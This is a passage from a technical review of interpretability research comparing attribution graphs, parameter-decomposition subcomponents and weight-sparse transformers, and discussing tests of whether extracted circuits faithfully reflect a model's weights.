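No single fixed number describes the connection between two neurons in a gated MLP, because the edge depends on two dot products, $p_t \cdot d_s$ and $q_t \cdot d_s$. Both are fixed and, unlike a transcoder's virtual weights, come entirely from the model's own matrices, but how much each contributes to the edge depends on the prompt. Suppose $p_t \cdot d_s$ is 1 and $q_t \cdot d_s$ is −1. If $q_t \cdot x$ is 3 and $p_t \cdot x$ is 1, the bracket equals 2. If those last two values are swapped, it equals −2, so the edge changes sign although the weights, the source's activation and the attention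 are all the same.

To test the edges, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them on each example. Keeping about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness of over 80%. Direct edges worked better than edges that also included effects passing through other neurons. This supports the edge rule, but 100,000 edges is about 100 per neuron, too many to follow by hand.

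### What the neuron circuits contain

On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers sorted 23 of these with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match those in the earlier transcoder graph of Haiku, a different model. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers chose both the 23 neurons and the amount of scaling by hand, so this shows that a sensible pathway exists in the circuit but not what the other 234 neurons do.

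A test of one "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions is more informative about the weights. By changing only this neuron, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. The neuron therefore has a similar role across many prompts, and its location in the weight matrices is known.

Neurons can also have a consistent role in one task that is hard to recognise from ordinary text. Over 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by how often its contribution was higher for a random sum ending in a given digit than for a random other sum. One neuron scored 0.990 for sums ending in 7. Its automatic description, based on other text, mentions years such as 2017 and 1797, which suggests that it responds to numbers ending in 7 in general. Another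 scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Either the description is poor or the same weights also have an unrelated function.

As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder after division by other numbers. For divisors such as 3 and 7, which should not matter in decimal addition, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

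The researchers removed 12 neurons from all these task circuits by hand. These neurons were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset, so they seemed uninformative about any particular task. Removing them makes a graph easier to read, but a part that is active on every prompt can still be essential to the computation.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they later built the ADAG clustering method.

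### Edges between subcomponents

The subcomponents found by adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) cover the attention matrices as well as the MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues used them as nodes in graphs of the four-layer model they had decomposed. A subcomponent $u_c v_c^{\top}$ reads the amount $a_c = v_c \cdot x$ from its input, and the edge from an earlier subcomponent $s$ to a later one $t$ is

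$$\mathrm{attr}(s \to t) = \left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} a_s \, g_s.$$

Here $g_s$ is the source's causal importance, so a source that isn't needed on the prompt gets no edges. The star means the software stops gradients from flowing through any subcomponent other than the source. Suppose raising A by 1 raises C by 1 directly and also raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises C by 3. The ordinary derivative of C with respect to A is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Stopping the gradient through B leaves only the direct effect of 1, and B's effect on C gets its own edge.

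How much of this derivative comes from the weights depends on what lies between the two subcomponents. If there is only the residual stream, it is the dot product $v_t \cdot u_s$, apart from normalisation. This is a virtual weight computed from pieces of the model's own matrices. If the source is in the first matrix of an MLP and the target is in the second, the path runs through the neurons, and the derivative becomes

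$$\sum_i v_{t,i}\,\phi'(z_i)\,u_{s,i},$$

where $\phi'(z_i)$ is the slope of the nonlinear function at neuron $i$'s current input. The slopes change with the prompt, so this edge has no single fixed factor. A transcoder graph avoids the problem only by replacing the MLP.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model uses hundreds of subcomponents even on this short prompt, most of them for predictions at other positions or for other words. To find the ones that matter for "her", Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values, requiring only that the model still predict "her" after "lost".

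One method of building the graph included random and adversarial removal of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents, as in VPD's training, and produced a graph with 150 nodes. The other only multiplied each subcomponent by its importance, without testing other combinations, and produced a graph with six nodes.

The six nodes form two interpretable paths. In the first, subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". A value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer then carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". The second path starts at "lost" and runs through two subcomponents in the third MLP layer, which detect a verb and raise the probability of an object pronoun.

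Both paths are also prominent in the 150-node graph. Deleting the first path's last subcomponent from the original model changed the top prediction from "her" to "his", which is evidence that the model relies on that path.

The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun in the original model and under each way of treating the parts outside the graph. It also includes results for the graph of the matching sentence about a prince.

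| Graph | Original model | Each part scaled by its importance | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, 150 nodes | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Princess, 6 nodes | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Prince, 160 nodes | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-node graph does very well on the usual test, and it also works on a new sentence, "The lady lost her crown", with the same six subcomponents at the same positions. But the probability of "her" falls nearly to zero when the other parts left in the model are chosen adversarially. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but cannot suppress other paths that lead to different words. If those paths stay in the model without the parts that normally counter them, the model predicts another word. When they used random removal to prune the graph, they got 14 nodes,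 but the probability under adversarial removal was still below 0.0005.

Another warning sign is that the six-node graph gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the complete model's, so the graph must leave out computations that favour other words. The 150-node graph has the same fault when each part is scaled by its importance. This happens partly because the pruning objective rewards a high probability for "her" instead of a match to the complete model's probabilities.

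The larger graph is not complete either. Its probability of 0.443 comes from an adversarial search of only four steps. Longer searches degraded the decomposition as a whole far more, so a longer search would probably lower this number too.

A second example provides some evidence that the adversarial test is informative about how the model works, even though adversarial removal may create strange combinations that never occur in the real model. On the text "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the graph has 158 nodes. Deleting the graph's five output subcomponents in the second attention layer at the last position lowered the probability to 0.015 in the original model. In the graph, the same deletion lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial removal, but left it at about 1.000 when each part was scaled by its importance. In this one comparison, the adversarial version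 predicted the effect of editing the real model and the simpler version did not.

If the result holds more widely, it affects most methods for finding circuits, including the neuron circuits above, because they also test one fixed way of removing everything outside the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues believe it applies to a large share of published work. However, they have not run the adversarial search on other researchers' circuits, and circuits tested by setting neurons to their averages might do better than those tested by setting subcomponents to zero.

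### The same sentence about a prince

For "The prince lost his crown", adversarial pruning kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the 150-subcomponent princess graph. The shared subcomponents include the path that detects the verb and promotes an object pronoun. The subcomponents that carry information about being female are absent from the prince graph, as expected.

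Three tokens come before the prediction, and an average position uses 205 subcomponents, so there are about 615 candidate nodes. As a rough estimate, two graphs of 150 and 160 nodes chosen at random from the same 615 would share about 39. The actual graphs share 95, well above that, although subcomponents needed on nearly every token would appear in both graphs anyway.

The remaining differences are harder to interpret. The two prunings used different penalties on the number of nodes, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the Pythia models that repeated extractions of a circuit can differ even when the task stays the same. Pruning the princess sentence several times would show how many of the 55 missing nodes are due to the change of word.

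Simple pruning again left six nodes for the prince sentence, arranged in two similar paths, but none of them is among the six for the princess sentence. Both subcomponents on the prince's verb path do appear in the princess's 150-node graph, so the pruning kept different members of a larger shared set. Someone who compared only the small graphs might wrongly conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two sentences.

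The small graphs suggested one hypothesis, that the model predicts "his" by default and needs a specific signal to choose "her". The gender subcomponents in the prince graph also respond in female contexts, though less often, so they are not specifically male. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the prince graph, the model predicted "his".

### Fixed and prompt-dependent strength in attention

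None of these edges has a matching number that can be read from the weights alone. For attention scores, Bushnaq and colleagues define both an input-specific number and a matching one from the weights. A head's scores depend on the matrix $W_{QK}$, which is built from $W_Q$ for the query position and $W_K$ for the key position. VPD writes both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as sums of subcomponents, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs, with one subcomponent from each matrix.

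Take a query subcomponent $u_i v_i^{\top}$ and a key subcomponent $u_j v_j^{\top}$, and let $u_i^h$ and $u_j^h$ be the parts of their write directions that belong to head $h$. The contribution of the pair to the score between positions $q$ and $k$ is

$$D_{ij} = (v_i \cdot x_q)\,(v_j \cdot x_k)\,\big(u_i^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_j^h\big).$$

$R_\tau$ is the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply, and it depends only on the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. This contribution is the data-dependent interaction strength. The static interaction strength replaces the two readings from the prompt with the lengths of the read directions:

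$$S_{ij} = s_i s_j\, \|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|\,\big(u_i^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_j^h\big).$$

The signs $s_i$ and $s_j$ (each +1 or −1) are needed because negating both $u$ and $v$ leaves a subcomponent unchanged, so the weights alone do not determine which sign its activation usually has. Each is set to the sign of the subcomponent's average activation on tokens where the subcomponent is important. The static measure uses no other information from data. This choice of sign can mislead if a subcomponent has one use when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, which the researchers observed in some decompositions.

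Dividing one formula by the other shows how the two measures are related:

$$D_{ij} = S_{ij} \times \frac{s_i\,(v_i \cdot x_q)}{\|v_i\|} \times \frac{s_j\,(v_j \cdot x_k)}{\|v_j\|}.$$

The last two factors are how far the vectors at the current and earlier positions point along the two read directions. As a made-up example, suppose the static strength between a subcomponent for "is" and one for "it" is 0.5 at a distance of one token. If the readings are 4 on "is" and 3 on "it", the pair adds 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6 to the score. If the earlier word is "she" instead and the key reading falls to 0.1, the pair adds 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2.

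This is probably the closest link yet between a quantity in the weights and a quantity computed on a prompt. The query-key attributions of Kamath and colleagues have the same form, but their fixed factor depends on the features of a separately trained autoencoder, and their error differs on every prompt. Here the fixed factor comes from pieces of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the error in reconstructing the weights from those pieces is a fixed matrix. However, the numbers depend on the particular decomposition, and VPD runs with different random seeds match each other poorly.

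The list of pairs is also short enough to examine, since the second attention layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs for each head and distance. Each head has its own softmax, which makes static strengths hard to compare between heads, so the researchers standardise the strengths within each head.

#### The previous-token pair

In one of these pairs, the query and key subcomponents are the largest in their matrices and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In several heads, the pair's static strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Based on the weights, one would therefore expect the pair to make these heads attend to recent tokens at any position in the sequence.

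When the researchers deleted the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Deleting any other query subcomponent did not visibly change the average attention pattern. On individual prompts, subtracting this pair's contribution from the attention scores also removed most of the attention to recent tokens. The head that earlier methods would label the "previous-token head" is therefore one of several that perform this function.

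This is the easiest case for a static measure, because both subcomponents are needed almost everywhere, so the prompt makes little difference. The same query subcomponent also interacts, most strongly at longer distances, with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and newlines, which is important on only 16% of tokens. The static strength of this second pair shows what happens if there is a bracket some way back, but whether there is one depends on the prompt.

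Both pairs reappear in the graph for "<u,v". In the second attention layer, the graph contains only this query subcomponent at "v" and the previous-token and punctuation key subcomponents at "<". The weights thus helped explain nodes in a graph traced on a particular prompt. Since the query is active nearly everywhere and does not depend on the comma, the researchers tested whether the model would also close the bracket straight after "u". Its top prediction was ">", with a probability of 0.119.

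#### The "it is" pair

The pair for "it is" depends much more on the prompt. Its query subcomponent activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", but the subcomponent is usually important only after words like "it", "there" and "here", not in phrases like "she is".

The static strengths suggest why. The query subcomponent interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there". Neither is active after "she", so the query has nothing to match and removing it changes little. The static strength is greatest in one head and second greatest in another, which indicates where the match should happen. On the prompts that Bushnaq and colleagues display, the "it" pair contributes in the same two heads and almost nowhere else.

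Agreement in a single pair of heads is modest evidence, particularly since the static strength is a factor in the contribution and the pair was chosen for its large static strength. A stronger test would be to delete the key subcomponent for "it" and check whether the query subcomponent stops being important on "it is".

On these prompts, the detector also does not distinguish "It is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing, from "It is mine", and it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A label such as "detects it is" would hide these mistakes, while the two measures show when the match occurs and how strong it is.

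### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

An attribution graph cannot replace the model, even when its nodes are the model's own parts. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish it from a computational graph, which specifies how to calculate each node from the nodes before it, so anyone with a complete one could run it on an input and get the output. An attribution graph gives only the size of each influence on one prompt, which is not enough to calculate the output without the original model.

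Nodes that compute different functions can have identical attribution graphs on a given input. Suppose one node computes the product $s_1 s_2$ and another computes $1.5\,s_1 + s_2$. When $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 3$, both output 6, and under RelP's halving rule both have two incoming edges of 3. If $s_1$ drops to 0 while $s_2$ stays at 3, the first node outputs 0 and the second outputs 3. To tell them apart, we need either the function that joins the nodes or measurements on more inputs.

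This limits what the VPD graphs can show about the weights. Their nodes are subcomponents, fixed pieces of the matrices that VPD tests by removing them. But the edges are gradients, so they tend to understate influence through a head that already gives one token nearly all of its attention, as in the earlier example of a score of 10. A subcomponent can therefore be essential and still have only weak outgoing edges.

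Graphs that freeze attention avoid this error but leave out the influence of queries and keys. The static and data-dependent strengths also avoid it, because they divide the score exactly instead of estimating a change in attention. But these strengths describe only the score, one attention layer at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet studied how subcomponents in different attention layers combine.

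For the MLPs, a computational graph would have to describe what happens when several subcomponents feed the same neuron. Because the neuron's function is nonlinear, the effect of one subcomponent can depend on which others are active. With 20 active subcomponents, 190 pairs could interact in this way, as could larger groups.

In a preliminary study, Bushnaq and colleagues report that these interactions seem simpler than the worst case, though they call the evidence far from definitive. They speculate that VPD's training may be responsible, since it is hard for many subcomponents to be removable in any combination if many of them interact.

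## Does training a model with sparse weights make the two descriptions agree?

The methods described so far take an ordinary model and look for units whose connections are few enough to read. The alternative is to train a model with few connections from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Almost all the weights in their models are exactly zero, so a person can sometimes draw the complete circuit for a simple task.

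### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues train GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start from a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and keep progressively fewer entries over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Training determines which weights survive. It still computes gradients for the zeroed entries, so one of them can return if an update makes it large enough.

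Unlike an ordinary model's residual stream, a sparse model's has preferred axes, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros in the model's matrices. Each coordinate of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, is therefore a natural unit to examine.

The zeros also remove most accidental connections. One neuron directly affects another in a later layer only if it writes to a channel that the later neuron reads. Suppose each neuron writes to four of the 2,048 channels and reads from four, all chosen at random. Over 99% of pairs would then share no channel and have a virtual weight of exactly zero, which almost never occurs in an ordinary model. In his note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the big advantage of this approach is the certainty that no interference weights remain. However, the remaining weights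 can still serve more than one purpose. In the harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions.

### Pruning the model to one task

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and the points where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are nonzero entries in the weight matrices. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges: one neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel.

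For each task, they train a mask that keeps or deletes each node, with a penalty on the number kept. Deleting a node means fixing its activation at its average over the training text. The mask is the same for every prompt in the task and every token position. They stop pruning at a chosen loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits to help it reach that loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

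The 16-fold reduction in size mentioned earlier comes from pruning a sparse and a dense model of similar overall ability in this way and comparing the number of edges left. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test, deleting only the circuit's few nodes from the sparse model, and this severely damaged its performance on the task.

### How the model closes a string

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

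At the opening token, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its key, which makes the last token attend to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token and raises the logit of the matching mark.

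| Part of the circuit | After a double mark | After a single mark |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that detects a mark | Positive | Positive |
| Neuron for the type of mark | Positive | Negative |
| Where the head attends | The opening mark | The opening mark |
| What the head copies | A positive value | A negative value |
| Token it promotes | Closing double mark | Closing single mark |

Attribution graphs of the two prompts would use the same weights. Apart from normalisation, a contribution from one of these nodes to another is an activation multiplied by a single entry in one of the model's own matrices. There are no error nodes because there is no transcoder. The activations, attention values and normalisation divisors still depend on the prompt, although in this circuit even the query hardly does. Fixing the query at a constant value on all the training text raised the loss only about a sixth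 as much as setting it to zero.

Gao and colleagues therefore describe their circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". The circuits are global within a task, because one set of weights covers all its prompts, but the mask depends on which task the researchers choose. A pruned circuit also includes the constant averages that replace deleted nodes, and these are not in the list of weights. Outside the task, some nodes in these circuits keep the same meaning on all the training text and others do not.

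Gao and colleagues would like to read circuits by following edges from one node to the next, without choosing a task. This looks possible for closing strings, since the two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. It looks harder for the other two circuits they studied by hand. The components that track whether a variable holds a set or a string have 100 edges. Those that count nested brackets have 283, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

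### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

The bracket circuit is the best evidence that these descriptions apply beyond the prompts used to find them. The model must predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each open bracket counts as 1. One bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model does make this mistake. As the circuit predicts, it also closes a flat list twice if a comment before the list contains unmatched open brackets.

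These predictions could have failed, and Gao and colleagues tested them on the whole model instead of the pruned one. But they chose the three circuits partly because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work.

### The cost in capability

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones the same gives smaller circuits and a lower loss, because the model can choose among more connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero connections. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

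Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

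### Readable circuits that describe the wrong computation

A circuit made entirely of the model's weights can still misrepresent how the model uses them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then ran several tests of whether they matched the models.

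In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task, which was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same text about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the model never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by selectively deleting parts of the model.

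Another circuit for choosing "he" or "she" left out an important step. In the complete model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond almost only to names, so the head copies little else. The circuit's weights are real, but it finds the name in a different way from the model.

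Individual nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit and the complete model. One node in a circuit for questions was negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, but in the complete model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish questions from other sentences. This can happen because pruning replaces most of a node's inputs with constants, so the same incoming weights produce different activations.

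The most telling test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning with 100 random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. When Drori tested these circuits on sentences whose two names had the same gender, many of them gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, so they had relied on the second name. Drori reports that the original model got such sentences right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name.

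Normalisation explains part of the problem. The model divides the residual stream by its length before computing logits, and pruning shortens the stream. Suppose the stream in the complete model has length 50 and a component of 5 in the direction that promotes the right answer. After normalisation, the component is 0.1. If the pruned stream has length 2 and a component of 1, the normalised component is 0.5, although the circuit supplies only a fifth of the original signal. Drori tried fixing the divisors at their original values, but this did not solve the problem. The circuits became much larger, and they handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

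Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". The results therefore do not show that the string circuit is wrong. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using averages is a fairly weak test. A stricter test would replace each deleted node with values it takes on other text, and in their early experiments this was much harder for circuits to pass.

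Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. One commenter on the post, who refers to "our experiments" and so may have worked on the original paper, praised the examples of nodes and attention patterns that change after pruning. They were surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. Another commenter reported similar problems when pruning graphs made from parameter decomposition, and recommended adversarial ablation to catch deletions whose effects cancel out.

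Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because pruning the graphs does not directly minimise the loss on a task, but did not test this.

### Explaining single weights

Pruning to a task causes these difficulties, so it would help to explain weights without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

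They set the weight to zero and measure how much the output probabilities change at every token. They then give the passages with the largest changes to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to predict when the weight matters. For example, one function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere, restore it only where the function is true, and measure how much of the damage this undoes. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is present only where the function $f$ is true, then

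$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}.$$

The inverse is calculated the same way as the recovery, but with the weight present only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8.

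A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes functions that are always true, which would recover everything without explaining anything. A function true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested MLP weights from the sparse Python model, from a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained, and from Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score on ten further samples of text was reliably high enough.

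| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have such a description, but none of these columns match that range. The last column is the strictest and probably the safest to rely on.

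Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of reliable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. More than four fifths of the nonzero weights were unreliable even in the best model. Weights with a large effect on the loss were reliable more often, about a quarter of the time in the sparse models. Changing the language model that wrote the functions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

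The low rate for dense models doesn't show that they lack separable parts, because such parts need not line up with single matrix entries.

The method can separate jobs that a neuron's activation combines. One neuron in the Python model has nine input weights that matter for different kinds of number, including those with one, two or three digits, although the neuron seems simply to detect numbers. Earlier text can also determine when a fixed weight matters. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, no function of the current token alone scored above −0.98, because a quotation mark can open or close a string. The best score rose to 0.83 with functions that could look back up to eight tokens.

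Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A short Python function also can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that the method cannot describe.

### Sparse connections in a replacement model

Researchers can also leave the original model dense and make the connections in its replacement model sparse. In an earlier preliminary experiment, *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), Drori trained cross-layer transcoders for Pythia-70m, along with sparse autoencoders for the attention layers. A learned mask $M_{st}$, equal to 0 or 1, multiplies every virtual weight $V_{st}$. Leaving out biases and the input from the embeddings, the activation of a later feature is

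$$a_t = \phi\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\, V_{st}\, a_s\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is a function that keeps only the most active features. The mask does not change with the prompt, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Training penalises the number of connections, errors in reconstructing the original activations, and differences between the transcoder's features with and without the mask.

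Like ERA and TWERA, the mask can discard a large weight between features that never occur together, but it can also keep a negative weight that regularly turns a feature off. Any attribution graph drawn from this replacement model could contain only connections on a fixed list. However, the replacement model still takes its attention patterns from the original model and does not explain them.

As expected, reconstruction improved when features had more connections, but errors stayed high and many features never activated. In the version Drori examined most closely, a typical feature had about 100 connections. One feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, most apparently from features for "of" in different contexts. This looks like feature splitting, since the original model may use a single direction for "of". Drori doubted that these connections were more informative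 than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, and expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

Fewer connections would not guarantee a more faithful account either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders can collapse a chain of steps, as one did with the Copenhagen features.

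### Do the findings carry over to ordinary models?

Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models use similar circuits, and they offer some indirect evidence. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens well or badly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. Dense models of similar ability also make the bracket mistake on long lists. Averaging over the context would explain that mistake in dense models too, but so might other mechanisms that weaken with distance.

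To connect sparse and dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense one. A bridge before each attention and MLP layer has one part that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that converts them back. They trained for accurate conversion, and also for hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other to produce the dense model's output.

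They tested two bridged pairs of four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark and calculated how it would change if a double mark became a single one. They then converted this change with the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but the effect was weaker.

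These experiments suggest that the two models represent the same information in ways that a bridge can translate, but they don't show that the same connections compute it. The bridges match activations between layers, and within a layer the dense model could reach the same result through many more weights. Training also covers only hybrids that switch between models once, although a network with eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, has 256 possible mixtures. Showing that the connections correspond would require a different experiment, such as deleting an edge from the sparse circuit and checking whether a matching edit to the dense model's weights has the same effect.

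Sheng and Fu's comparison, described earlier, is another reason for caution. The groups of connections they extracted from an ordinary model and a sparse one overlapped little. But their models had no bridges, so nothing in training encouraged the circuits to match.

Gao and colleagues suggest building bridged sparse models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which should take much less compute than covering everything a large model does. The resulting circuits would still need tests on prompts outside that narrow set, because Drori's pronoun circuits failed when the two names had the same gender.

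## What tests would show that a graph has found structure in the weights?

Every edge in an attribution graph depends partly on fixed weights, so every graph carries some information about them. It is harder to show that the model relies on a connection across many inputs, or that a node is a separable part of the weights. Five tests would provide evidence of this, listed here from weakest to strongest:

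1. The same edges appear on new prompts.
2. Researchers predict edges from the weights before they run the prompts.
3. The method finds the right mechanism in a constructed network, where researchers already know the answer.
4. The model still produces the behaviour after researchers ablate (remove or replace) everything outside the graph.
5. Researchers edit the weights and correctly predict the effects on all inputs.

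### Edges that recur on new prompts

If an edge from "Texas" to "Austin" appears on several unrelated prompts, the connection operates in more than one context. Recurrence proves only that, because interference can also recur, for example between two features that respond to the same word. Features that are active on nearly every token also produce recurring edges, and prompts that only reword one question are not independent tests of whether an edge recurs.

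Researchers have run versions of this test on circuits, with mixed results. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions often selected different edges, but *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three random seeds and different subsets of the data, for a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. However, agreement between runs of one method mainly shows that the method is repeatable, because a biased method would make the same mistakes in each run.

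Another version of the test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and try it on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit found on prompts with the names in this order scored −0.12 for faithfulness on such prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the first two names swapped. Circuits found on three other kinds of prompt also scored below zero on the original order. The scores depended more on the prompts used for testing than on those used to find the circuit, and we can't learn much about transfer from a circuit that fails on the kind of prompt it was found on.

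### Predicting edges from the weights

The second test requires researchers to state what they expect before they see the prompts. Nobody seems to have run it at scale. The WeightLens comparison came closest, but it matched only three connections, for two features on one prompt.

The main difficulty is that the weight is one of the factors multiplied to calculate an edge's strength, so strong weights would correlate with strong edges even if all those weights were interference. A fair test has to compare strong weights with other strong weights.

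Suppose a model is small enough to train twice from different random seeds. Olah and colleagues found that in toy networks, real weights agreed between two such runs, while interference weights did not. Researchers could match the features of the two models and choose 1,000 feature pairs with a large positive virtual weight in both. They would then build two comparison lists of pairs with the same activation frequencies as the chosen pairs. Pairs on the first list would have equally large weights in the first model but no matching connection in the second. Pairs on the other list would have ordinary weights. No feature would appear twice on a list, so one unusual feature couldn't dominate the result.

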